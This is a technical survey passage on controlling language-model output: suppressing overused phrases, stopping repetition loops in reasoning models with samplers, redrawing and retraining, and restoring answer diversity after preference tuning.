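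Such an instruction changes the model's input rather than the decoder, but like a decoding rule, it leaves the weights unchanged. It takes effect as soon as the developer saves the file, and the added sentence takes very little compute to process. Like a soft ban, it allows exceptions, in this case for relevant creatures, since a programmer working on a fantasy game may need goblins. With a soft ban, the sampler decides on exceptions by comparing probabilities, whereas with the instruction, the model judges what is relevant. OpenAI gives no figures for how well the instruction worked, but it published a command that lets Codex users remove it and allow the goblins again.

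The instruction also applied only to Codex. Any other application built on GPT-5.5 would have needed its own instruction, while a change to the weights affects everyone who uses the model.

FTPO or something like it might have been a third option, since it needs only a list, a few thousand generated texts and a short training run. However, a list with "goblin" and "gremlin" on it wouldn't have covered the raccoons and pigeons, and FTPO would have left the reward in place to encourage some new mannerism in the next model. Of these measures, only removing the reward dealt with the source, but it was also the slowest. About four months passed between the first measurement and the retirement of the Nerdy personality, and the model released after that still had the habit.

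### Later models

Stock phrases remained a problem after GPT-5.5, but it is unclear whether later models still overused goblins. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, warns that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions" and offers a prompt to reduce them. The prompt tells the model to avoid "delve", "leverage", "it's worth noting" and the "This isn't about X. It's about Y." construction, among others. According to TechFeed, the news site The Decoder reported on this list on September 5, 2026. The list includes no creatures, which is weak evidence that they had become less of a nuisance.

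OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* describes that model's writing as more concise and direct by default, and includes neither the warning about recurring phrases nor a list of words to avoid. This may mean that training reduced the problem, but confirming that would require counting overused phrases in both models.

Outside developers have few ways besides prompting to control the wording of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2. OpenAI's interface doesn't let them set the temperature or top-p for these models, and it doesn't return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which the Antislop Sampler needs in order to choose a replacement. Developers can still search the finished text for unwanted phrases and ask for another draft.

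## Endless loops in reasoning models: penalties, retries and retraining

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought, often tens of thousands of tokens, before it answers. If it starts repeating a passage, it may continue until it reaches its token limit, and the user pays for the text but gets no answer. Penalties applied during decoding stop many of these loops, but DRY, a penalty popular with people who run models on their own computers, lowered two small models' accuracy in mathematics by up to 14 points. Two developers report that a short fine-tuning run removed about nine in ten loops. In an experiment that used the same programming problems for both methods, resampling and retraining each helped by a similar amount, and the gains added up.

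### Why a reasoning model gets stuck

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, ran nine open reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if some 30-gram appeared in it at least 20 times. Every model looped under greedy decoding, and small models looped more often than large ones. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of its responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%.

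Developers train many small reasoning models, called "students", on text written by a larger "teacher" model. The student OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy responses, while its teacher looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping.

One such error occurs when the correct next step is hard to recognise. Suppose that at one point in a proof the teacher takes the correct step with probability 0.7 and restates an earlier fact with probability 0.3. The student can't distinguish the correct step from four other possible steps, so likelihood training spreads the 0.7 evenly and each of the five gets 0.14. Restating the fact is easy to learn and keeps its 0.3, which makes it the most likely choice. Greedy decoding then selects it every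 time the model returns to this point.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this with a small model that had to navigate a branching graph where the first turn was hard to learn. Under greedy decoding, the model moved back and forth between the start and the first branch. They then trained a version on walks that sometimes took a wrong branch and started over. At temperature 1, this version mostly escaped the loop, but its walks averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. It reached the goal 72% of the time within a budget that was almost always enough for the perfect learner.

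Loops also appeared in another version of the task, where nothing was hard to learn and the training walks took branches at random. The model learned to favour some branches slightly and favoured the same ones on later visits, so greedy decoding kept trying the same wrong branches. Accuracy was 44% under greedy decoding and about 99% at every higher temperature tested. Training on walks that favoured unvisited branches raised accuracy under greedy decoding to 100%. Raising the temperature is therefore a good remedy when the learning errors are small, but only a stopgap when they are large.

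Once a loop begins, each repetition makes another more likely, as Xu and colleagues found in earlier models. Very few looping examples in the training data are enough to cause this. When one training walk in a thousand was an endless loop, the graph model behaved normally at first, but after it had gone round a few times, its probability of going round again climbed towards 1. Ordinary pretraining text contains some passages that repeat many times, which could have the same effect.

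### When sampling can still leave a loop

In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang work out when a decoder can still leave a loop that has already begun. Given the text so far, the probability of another repetition is the product of the probabilities of the loop's tokens. If each token in a 20-token loop has probability 0.99, the model repeats the loop 82% of the time and averages fewer than five more repetitions. At 0.9999 per token, it averages about 500 more, or 10,000 tokens.

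Top-p sampling can make it impossible for a model to leave a loop. At p = 0.9, once the loop's next token has a probability of at least 0.9, the decoder discards every other token and has to pick that one. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. If every position in the loop locks and stays locked, the model repeats the passage until it reaches its token limit. Plain sampling never locks a position, because softmax gives every token some probability. Applying a low temperature before top-p lowers the threshold for locking. At a temperature of 0.7, an original probability of 0.823 is enough to guarantee a lock.

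These probabilities are easy to reach. Chen and Wang fed sentences repeated up to 200 times to eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Depending on the model, it took 5 to 71 repetitions before half of the sentences had a probability of at least 0.9 at every token.

A fixed penalty on the loop token's score only postpones the lock. Subtracting d from a token's score divides its odds against unpenalized tokens by e^d. Without a penalty, a lock is certain once the token's probability reaches 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. With a penalty of 1, the token's odds before the penalty must reach 9e, about 24.5 to 1, which is a probability of 0.961. Penalties of 2 and 3 raise the threshold to 0.985 and 0.9945. The lock can come sooner if the penalty also applies to competing tokens. After 200 repetitions, the typical token had a probability of about 0.9975 even in the model with the weakest reinforcement,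 so a penalty of 3 would not have broken the lock.

A penalty that keeps growing guarantees escape from a loop if it eventually exceeds the loop token's lead over tokens that haven't yet appeared in the text. A frequency penalty subtracts a set amount from a token's score for each earlier occurrence, so it keeps growing if it counts over the whole text. In the tests, a penalty counted this way left no passage locked at the end. But many programs count only recent tokens. llama.cpp, a widely used program for running open models, counts the last 64 by default. A word that occurs once in a 30-token loop can appear at most three times in that window, so the penalty stops growing after the third. With this window, a frequency penalty of 0.5 left between 56% and 99% of the passages locked on ten of the eleven models.

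Even when a model can escape a loop, it may do so too rarely to help. At temperature 0.6 without top-p, escape is always possible, yet Qwen3-4B still looped to the 3,000-token limit in 53 of 360 attempts at structured output such as lists, tables and JSON. With its recommended settings, which include top-p, it did so in 59.

Raising the temperature makes a model more likely to escape a loop, but only within a narrow range. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested six reasoning models on recent mathematics contests. Greedy decoding solved 30.6% of the problems, largely because many of its chains of thought ended in loops. Top-p sampling at 0.95 solved 42.4% at temperature 0.6, 37.5% at 1.0 and 27.4% at 1.3. Coding agents, which have to write exact commands, failed more abruptly as the temperature rose. With top-p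 at 0.9, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen agent fixed 36 of 100 software issues at temperature 1, one at 1.5 and none at 2.

### DRY and the loops it misses

DRY (short for "Don't Repeat Yourself") penalises a token only if it would extend a sequence that has already occurred. If a chain of thought contains "the word is the pair sorted" and the model has again written "the word is the pair", DRY lowers the score of "sorted" and leaves other tokens alone. In llama.cpp the penalty is

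0.8 × 1.75^(M − 2),

where M is the number of matching tokens just before the candidate. It is 0.8 for a match of two tokens, 4.3 for five and 70 for ten.

*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) reports that DRY cut the share of steps that extended a repeated sequence of at least four tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%, averaged over three models. A placebo that altered scores equally often, but without checking for repeated text, had almost no effect. DRY also roughly halved looping in two larger models, with 70 and 120 billion parameters, and slowed generation by less than 3%.

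Formatting has to repeat, so DRY stops matching at "sequence breakers", which by default are newlines, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. This protects tables and dialogue, but it also caps the penalty. If the longest stretch without a breaker in a loop has g tokens, M can't exceed g − 1, however many times the loop repeats. The maximum penalty is therefore 4.3 for g = 6, 7.5 for g = 7 and 13.1 for g = 8. JSON records and short lines often have no stretch longer than 8 tokens without a breaker, and loops are also most common in structured output. With default settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of its structured outputs and in none of its prose.

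Chen and Wang measured this weakness by inserting a colon after every g tokens in repeated sentences. Of the passages that locked into a loop under top-p alone, 61% also did so under DRY when g was 6, but only 0.2% did when g was 8. In ordinary generation on six models, all 199 loops that appeared under DRY had stretches of seven tokens or fewer.

Chen and Wang's remedy is a count term that grows with the number of repetitions instead of the length of the match. It counts how many times the last 24 tokens have already occurred with the same continuation, and it ignores breakers. The penalty is 0.8 when the count reaches two, then 2.4, 7.2 and 21.6. A developer can use it instead of DRY's length-based penalty or add it to DRY, a combination Chen and Wang call DRY-C. The table gives totals for 1,800 structured outputs from five models.

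| Sampler | Outputs with a loop | Loops that reached the token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 348 | 319 |
| DRY | 167 | 150 |
| DRY-C | 34 | 0 |
| Count term alone | 92 | 1 |

Loops still began under the count term, but most ended after a few repetitions. Added to DRY, it slowed generation by about 5%.

### What penalties cost in accuracy, copying and code

DRY can't distinguish a loop from a derivation that keeps using the same expression. Chen and Wang tested two models on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a harder set of math problems. The last two columns give the change in percentage points.

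| Model and test | Default accuracy | With DRY | With the count term alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | −14.2 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | −5.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | −11.4 | −1.0 |

In one case, Qwen correctly derived (a+5)(b+2) but then gave (a+5)(a+2) as its answer. More often it ran out of tokens, as it did on 58 of the 85 MATH-500 problems it lost because of DRY. DRY-C did no better than DRY because it keeps the length-based penalty.

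Weidmann and colleagues had found no such drop in accuracy. Their 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 92.1% on GSM8K without DRY and 92.0% with it, and they conclude that DRY is safe to leave on by default. Their version looked back over 1,024 tokens, while Chen and Wang's looked back over 4,096. When Chen and Wang shortened theirs to match, Qwen recovered 5 points on MATH-500 but was still 9.2 points below its default score. The remaining difference may come from model size or harder problems. The evidence is against using DRY by default for small models that reason at length.

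N-gram blocking did worse. On the 70-billion-parameter model it cost more than ten points on both GSM8K and MMLU.

Penalties also interfere with repetition that the user requested. Chen and Wang asked models for sentences copied several times, song choruses, and a fixed line in each of several notes, functions or SQL statements. DRY cut the completion rate from above 90% to about 10%. On the fixed-line tasks, which are the closest to ordinary programming, the rate fell from 100% to 8% for Llama and from 82% to zero for Qwen. In a related test, the models put extra spaces into later copies of a note, which avoided the match that triggers the penalty but made the copies inaccurate. With the count term alone, the models completed about half of the copying tasks that DRY had made them fail.

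The frequency penalty over a long window guarantees escape from loops, but at a strength of 0.1 it reduced the share of JSON outputs that a program could read from 27% to 16% for Qwen and from 13% to 4% for Llama. Each figure is based on only 45 outputs. A mild multiplicative penalty, which divides the positive scores of recent tokens by 1.1, raised the same shares to 51% and 36%. It prevented many endless loops, which also make JSON unreadable, though some still ran to the limit.

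Roush and colleagues combined top-nσ, a sampler that keeps only tokens whose scores are close to the highest, with a rule that always keeps the two most likely tokens. At temperature 2, the rule cut endless loops in forced long fiction from 75% to 2%. It also caused the clearest harm to coding agents, raising malformed commands from 0.06 to 9.6 per task, because it left a second choice open even where only one token was correct.

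Preventing loops doesn't necessarily improve the text. Roush and colleagues disabled the token that ends a text, so that eight models each had to write 16,000 tokens. At temperature 1, between 95% and 100% of the outputs ended in loops under most samplers. DRY reduced this to between 27% and 38% and made the text more varied, but another model's ratings of the writing, on a scale from 1 to 10, changed by at most 0.2 points. The models had to continue past the point where they would normally have stopped, so they may have had nothing useful left to add. Escaping a loop is more useful to a reasoning model that is halfway through a problem, because it can still reach an answer.

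### Training the model not to enter the loop

In July 2026, Liquid AI, which develops small language models, published *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*. The post, by Sam Paech, describes a training remedy named Antidoom. It reuses FTPO, which the Antislop researchers, led by Paech, designed to suppress overused phrases.

The program generates answers to hard problems at low temperature and searches them for passages that occur at least four times in a row and cover at least 60 characters. It marks the token that begins the first repetition as rejected and up to 20 other tokens that were likely under the model at that position as preferred. FTPO then trains the model on these examples. Loops most often began with "the" (11%), "So" (5%), "Alternatively" (3%) and "Wait" (3%). These words are useful in reasoning, so the program reduces their share of the training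 examples to avoid suppressing them too strongly.

Retraining reduced the share of answers with loops from 10.2% to 1.4% on an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B. On Qwen3.5-4B, another company's model, the share fell from 22.9% to 1% under greedy decoding. For LFM2.5, generating the training examples took about an hour on eight MI325 data-centre processors, and training took one to two hours on a single processor, for a total of about ten processor-hours. Decoding needs no extra computation afterwards.

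The training is easy to overdo. Liquid AI stops it when the preferred tokens beat the rejected one in about 35% of cases, whereas the main Antislop tests trained to 85%. Longer training tended to degrade the model and often created new loops. Even when training stops at the right time, it can expose other tokens that start loops, so Liquid AI sometimes repeats the procedure on the corrected model.

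Benchmark scores rose after training, and Liquid AI attributes the gain entirely to the reduction in loops. This is plausible because the training examples teach no mathematics or programming. Before training, scores rose with temperature as loops became rarer. After training, they were best at low temperatures and fell as the temperature neared 1.0. Some of the benefit developers have attributed to exploration at higher temperatures may therefore have come from avoiding loops. If Pipis and colleagues are right about the cause of loops, though, Antidoom blocks the model from returning to easy earlier steps but doesn't help it find the harder step that would make progress.

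All these results are the developer's own, and the post doesn't compare Antidoom with DRY, a count-based penalty or redrawing. Some support comes from a second developer, the Jais Team, which applied the method to six Arabic-centred models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters in *Jais 3* (2026). The team measured loops on 3,061 prompts not used in training, at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The table shows the share of answers with loops after supervised fine-tuning, after the FTPO stage that followed it, and in the final model, which had also gone through reinforcement learning.

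| Parameters | After supervised fine-tuning | After FTPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3.7 billion | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 32 billion | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 36 billion | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375 billion | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Average | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning had increased the average looping rate, which was 8.2% beforehand. Removing the loops raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on Arabic tests by about two points.

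The Jais Team call their test temperatures a stress test because they recommend running the models at 0.7 or 1.0. Before FTPO, the 7-billion-parameter model looped in 18.8% of answers at a temperature of 0.1 but in 7.7% at 0.6, so the benefit in everyday use is probably smaller than the averages suggest. They also used the same detector to find loops for training and to count them afterwards, so the count would miss loops if the model had learned to repeat itself in slightly different words.

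### Penalty, redrawing and retraining on the same problems

Jha (2026), in *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, compared the approaches on a model damaged by pruning. Ornith-1.5-122B is a mixture-of-experts model: each layer has 256 small networks ("experts") and uses only a few of them for each token. Jha removed three-quarters of the experts so that the model would fit in a 12-gigabyte file. On 120 programming problems, the pruned model got stuck in a loop 44 times, each time running until it hit the token limit. The full model, stored at the same low precision, never did, so the pruning caused the loops.

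The first remedy was a presence penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every token that appears in the recent text. Here the amount was 1.5 and the window was 20,480 tokens. The penalty raised the number of problems solved from 71 to 86 and cut the number of loops at the limit from 44 to 25. The model's maker recommends using no presence penalty for precise coding, but the pruned model gained more from looping less than it lost from the penalty. On another 124 problems the gain was smaller, from 74 to 80, and could have been due to chance.

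The second remedy was a program that checks whether the end of the text has begun to repeat and, if so, abandons the answer and starts another, up to three answers in total. On saved answers, the check caught 72 of 74 that had reached the length limit and would have wrongly stopped 2 of 360 that went on to pass. The program needs only the text, so it also works with commercial models that don't provide probabilities, as long as they provide the chain of thought.

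The third remedy trained small corrections to the remaining experts, layer by layer, to bring their output closer to that of the full model. It also restored two experts per layer. Unlike Antidoom, which targets the tokens that begin loops, this remedy tries to repair the damage from pruning. Jha fixed all the settings before running the final test on 130 new problems, with the same penalty throughout.

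| Problems solved out of 130 | First answer | Up to three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 89 | 104 |
| Penalty and trained corrections | 100 | 116 |

Redrawing added 15 or 16 problems and the corrections added 11 or 12, so each helped even when the other was already in use. The difference between 104 and 116 was statistically significant, with a 95% interval of 3 to 15 percentage points.

The corrected model took 1.7 times as long over the whole test, so the comparison held the number of answers equal but not the time. More redraws would not have closed the gap, because the program redraws only answers that loop or run out of tokens, and the uncorrected model had already finished 16 problems with wrong answers. Even if it had solved all the others, its total would have been 114. Choosing among several finished answers might have worked better, but that requires a way to recognise a correct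 one.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the trained corrections from that of the restored experts. In an earlier test on the 120 development problems, with one answer per problem, the model solved 84 with the penalty alone, 88 with the corrections added, and 93 with the experts added as well. Changing the weights doesn't always help. Jha also tried an edit that weakened parts of the model most active during loops. It raised the score from 71 to 81 on the problems used to design it, but lowered it from 74 to 68 on new ones.

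Jha repeated the test on two more pruned models with the same recipe. The number of problems solved rose from 63 to 109 for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, at 2.5 times the running time, and from 36 to 57 for Laguna-S-2.1, at 1.1 times. The full Laguna model solved 119 with the same penalty and redrawing, so the corrections recovered only about a quarter of the loss from pruning. After three attempts, 31 fewer of the pruned Laguna model's problems ended in a loop, but only 21 more had a correct solution, and the number with a finished wrong answer rose from 39 to 49.

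## Restoring diversity after preference tuning

Preference tuning tends to make a model's answers better but more alike. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model 10,000 times to invent a random person, and more than one name in ten was Astrid. Some of this narrowing follows from the training objective. A small change to the objective gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than raising the temperature, but the advantage disappeared on easier problems and shrank against better samplers. A prompt that asks for several answers with their probabilities can also restore variety, without training. In a November 2026 comparison, neither this prompt nor fine-tuning was better overall.

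### Why preference tuning narrows outputs

Write π(y) for the probability of output y under the tuned model, π_ref(y) for its probability under the reference model, and r(y) for its reward. RLHF maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over the tuned model's outputs and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so the objective is the average of r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Now define the distribution

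π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting turns the objective into

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is fixed, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best possible tuned model is π*. DPO has the same optimum.

The exponential causes the narrowing. Reward models usually learn from pairs of outputs, on the assumption that the odds of a rater preferring y to y′ are e^(r(y) − r(y′)). If 80% of raters prefer y, those odds are 4 to 1. If the reference model also gives y and y′ equal probability, the tuned model's odds at the optimum are 4^(1/β). With β = 0.1 that is 4^10, or about a million to one, so the answer that a fifth of the raters preferred practically disappears. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*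 (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. A 51% majority gives odds of 1.5 to 1 at β = 0.1, but 55 to 1 at 0.01.

The reward may also favour ordinary text. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) examined 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to give higher helpfulness scores to the answer that was more probable under an untuned model. If the reward contains a term a · log π_ref(y), the optimum gains a factor of π_ref(y)^(a/β). With a and β both at 0.1, an output that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely, even if the two are equally good.

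Supervised fine-tuning narrows outputs too, and can remove more variety than preference tuning. Zhang and colleagues also measured the variety of poems from successive versions of Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, as 1 minus the average similarity in meaning between poems. Variety fell from 45.4% before any tuning to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO then roughly halved it to 10.8%.

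### Separating entropy from the pull toward the reference model

Raising β would soften the optimum, but it would also hold the model closer to the reference model and give up some of the benefit of tuning. The two effects come together because the KL divergence is a difference between two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π).

H(π) is the tuned model's entropy. H(π, π_ref), the cross-entropy, is the average of −log π_ref(y) over the tuned model's outputs, and it is large when those outputs are improbable under the reference model. Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning (SPL), which gives each quantity its own weight:

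E[r(y)] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref).

The optimum is now proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) · e^(r(y)/α). Setting α equal to β gives ordinary preference tuning. The table shows the odds between two outputs at the optimum with β fixed at 0.1. In the middle column, 80% of raters prefer one output and the reference model gives both the same probability. In the last column, raters are indifferent and the reference model makes one output 1,000 times as likely as the other.

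| α | Raters split 80–20 | Reference model favours one by 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary tuning) | 1,048,576 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 1,024 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

At α = 1 the tuned model would reproduce the raters' split exactly, but it would keep very little of the reference model's ranking, which helps separate fluent text from garbled text. Slocum and colleagues got the best results with intermediate values of α.

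SPL doesn't require reinforcement learning. DPO's loss compares the log-odds of the preferred answer under the tuned model with its log-odds under the reference model, and multiplies both by β. SPL replaces the β on the tuned model's log-odds with α, so a developer only has to change one constant in an existing training program. SPL does for preference tuning roughly what the recall-oriented c-Div loss does for likelihood training.

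### Temperature for tokens and temperature for whole texts

At the optimum, SPL's probabilities are DPO's raised to the power β/α and normalized. The ratio α/β therefore works like a temperature for whole texts. Ordinary temperature adjusts the probabilities at each token separately, which can change which text is most likely.

Suppose a text begins with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4). The next token after A is x with probability 0.5, or one of ten other tokens with probability 0.05 each. The next token after B is y with probability 0.7 or z with probability 0.3.

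| Text | Original | Token-level temperature 2 | Sequence-level temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ax | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.174 |
| A and another token (ten texts) | 0.03 each | 0.04 each | 0.055 each |
| By | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.168 |
| Bz | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.110 |

Token-level temperature more than halves the probability of Ax, because flattening the distribution over the eleven options after A shifts much of x's probability to the others. By ends up twice as likely as Ax. Sequence-level temperature takes the square root of each text's probability and then rescales, so Ax remains more likely than By.

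However, preserving the ranking of texts by probability doesn't stop poor ones from becoming more likely. The ten weak continuations of A start with a combined probability of 0.30, which rises to 0.42 with token-level temperature and 0.55 with sequence-level temperature. SPL probably stays coherent in practice because it trains on pairs of real answers, rather than because it preserves the ranking. This training evens out the probabilities of sensible texts and does little to raise those of garbled ones.

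When the output is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer, the two kinds of temperature are identical, so a developer can change the decoding setting instead. In longer texts, a higher temperature may change the wording more than the substance. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) notes that raising the temperature changes the tokens in a solution to a problem, but not necessarily the approach. *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, found that open-ended answers from tuned models stayed similar in meaning even at high temperatures.

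### Where Soft Preference Learning beat a raised temperature

Slocum and colleagues tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on a public set of human preferences. They varied α/β from 1, which is DPO, to 11. They ran the DPO model at temperatures from 1 to 1.5 and also combined higher temperatures with top-p, top-k and min-p sampling, stopping where nearly all the text became nonsense. To measure variety, they drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts.

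The three measures of quality were the win rate against an older GPT-4 model on a separate set of queries, the score from a separately trained reward model, and the cross-entropy under the reference model. The three measures of variety were difference in meaning, logical disagreement, and difference in content. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the win rates and rated logical disagreement and difference in content.

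Pairing each quality measure with each variety measure gives nine trade-off curves for each method. SPL dominated DPO with a raised temperature on all nine, but it beat every decoding method on only six, because other samplers, especially min-p, were competitive. The comparison included no human ratings, and each point on SPL's curve needed its own training run.

The mathematics tests show the limits of the advantage more clearly. Slocum and colleagues trained another 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and sampled 128 answers to each problem. The table gives pass@128, in percent, for GSM8K and the harder MATH.

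| Problems | DPO, temperature 1 | DPO, temperature 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, hard | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| MATH, hard | 28.0 | 30.6 | 29.2 | 31.9 |
| GSM8K, medium | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| MATH, medium | 69.1 | 62.7 | 62.0 | 67.0 |
| GSM8K, easy | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| MATH, easy | 92.8 | 94.5 | 92.6 | 86.1 |

With multiple attempts, SPL came first only on the hard problems, and the best value of α/β differed between GSM8K and MATH. On hard GSM8K problems, raising α/β from 1.1 to 1.2 dropped SPL from first place to below plain DPO. SPL's lead on hard MATH problems was about one point, which is small for a sample of 200 problems. With a single attempt, plain DPO was best at every level of difficulty. On easy GSM8K problems, DPO solved 34%, compared with 24% for SPL at 1.1.

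Slocum and colleagues repeated the test with min-p sampling for both methods. Results on hard problems were mixed, with DPO doing best on GSM8K and SPL on MATH. They explain that a temperature just above 1 adds enough variety for these problems, and min-p can repair the little damage it does. They expect SPL to gain more on harder problems with more attempts, which would require a higher temperature.

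### Training on different examples

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) uses the same loss as DPO but chooses the training pairs differently. It samples many answers to a prompt and scores them with a reward model. DPO would pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. DivPO pairs the rarest answer within a set distance ρ of the top score, as the preferred answer, with the most common answer within ρ of the bottom score, as the rejected one. A larger ρ gives more variety but allows lower scores.

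Lanchantin and colleagues asked models to invent a random person, then counted distinct names, cities and occupations as a share of valid outputs. The average was 24% for the original Llama model, 9% after DPO and 54% after DivPO. Both methods drew new samples throughout training. Almost all of DivPO's outputs were in the required format, compared with 46% of the original model's. The gain is large, but the model was trained on the single prompt used in the test.

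The second task was to list five words for a story with a given title, and the test used new titles. The reported 74.6% increase in "story diversity" over DPO refers to these word lists. At that setting, DivPO's answers beat the original model's in 68% of comparisons, while DPO's did so in 84%. With a smaller ρ, DivPO matched DPO's win rate but produced only 10% more distinct words. When the original model wrote full stories from the lists, the stories from DivPO's lists had 15% more distinct words than those from DPO's, with a slightly lower reward score. Lanchantin and colleagues varied the temperature of the original model but not of the DPO model, so they did not test the easiest alternative to DivPO.

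A developer who has examples of the variety they want may not need preference data. Under likelihood training, the optimal model matches the distribution of its training data, without the sharpening that preference tuning adds. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this with the collision ratio, the chance that two answers from the model match divided by the chance that two people's answers match. If people split 60–40 on a question, two of them give the same answer 52% of the time. A model that always gives the majority answer therefore has a ratio of 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

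Four instruction-tuned models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, were fine-tuned on answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth started close to 1. After about 3,000 examples, every model stayed within 10% of 1 on every survey. Smaller training sets could move the ratio away from 1. On one survey, the ratio of the model that started near 1 rose to 2.2 before it recovered. On programming problems, where two of the models started out more varied than human programmers, fine-tuning moved the ratio toward 1 whether it started above or below.

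Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the model's chance of a match can't differ from people's by more than the square root of the KL divergence between their distributions. If the divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1, so a model that learns the human distribution closely must also learn its variety. The reverse doesn't hold, because if people split 60/40 between two answers, a model that swaps those percentages also has a ratio of 1. The main survey comparison also lacks a temperature baseline, although adjusting the temperature could have lowered the ratio for these single-choice answers.

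Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that output variety fell as they fine-tuned models on more examples from an ordinary instruction dataset. They also fine-tuned models on short stories limited to 5, 14 or 48 topics, and the output was more varied when the training stories covered more topics. This fits the survey results, since fine-tuning moves a model toward its data whether the data are varied or narrow.

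One remedy separates what a text is about from how the model writes it. The model is pretrained on passages that each begin with short tags for topic, location and other content. Fine-tuning leaves nearly all of the tags out of the loss, so the model keeps choosing tags as it did in pretraining and learns only how to answer once it has them. Given a prompt, the model writes tags first and then the text. In stories from a 2.5-billion-parameter model, this method closed about 85% of the gap in variety between ordinary fine-tuning and the untuned model. It also gave more variety at the same quality across temperatures from 0.6 to 1.1. Average scores on knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed.

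Most of the method's benefit disappeared without tagged pretraining data, so it is of little use to a developer who starts from an existing model. Even the untuned model is an imperfect target for restoring diversity, since Wu and Farnia found that the outputs of such models are less varied than their training data.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues argue that tuned models still contain much of the lost variety, and that a different prompt can recover it. Their method, verbalized sampling, asks the model for five answers sampled from the full range of possible answers, each with its probability. A tuned model asked for one joke about coffee gives its most typical joke, but when asked for five jokes with probabilities, it gives its most typical list, which has to contain several jokes. The developer doesn't need the model's weights or token probabilities,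 and can ask for less likely answers by setting an upper limit on their stated probability.

Verbalized sampling increased variety in meaning by 1.6 to 2.1 times over direct prompting across poems, stories and jokes. On the Tulu 3 models, it kept variety at about 30% through the stages of tuning, which after DPO was about two-thirds of the untuned model's variety. It also gave a better trade-off than direct prompting at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4, and developers can combine it with changes in temperature.

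Prompting the model for several answers without probabilities is simpler and produces part of the gain. Human raters compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Direct request | List of answers | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from also asking for probabilities on simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, a plain request for all possible answers covered 92.8% of the correct ones, and a request that also asked for probabilities covered 87.2%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, coverage was 92.4% without probabilities and 93.8% with them.

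Larger models gained more from verbalized sampling, and smaller ones sometimes wrote worse when the prompt asked for several answers. Larger models may also have more variety to recover. Springer and colleagues compared tuned Qwen and Llama models of up to 72 billion parameters with their untuned versions. The untuned models became more varied with size, while the tuned ones generally became less varied. Asking for several answers in one conversation narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

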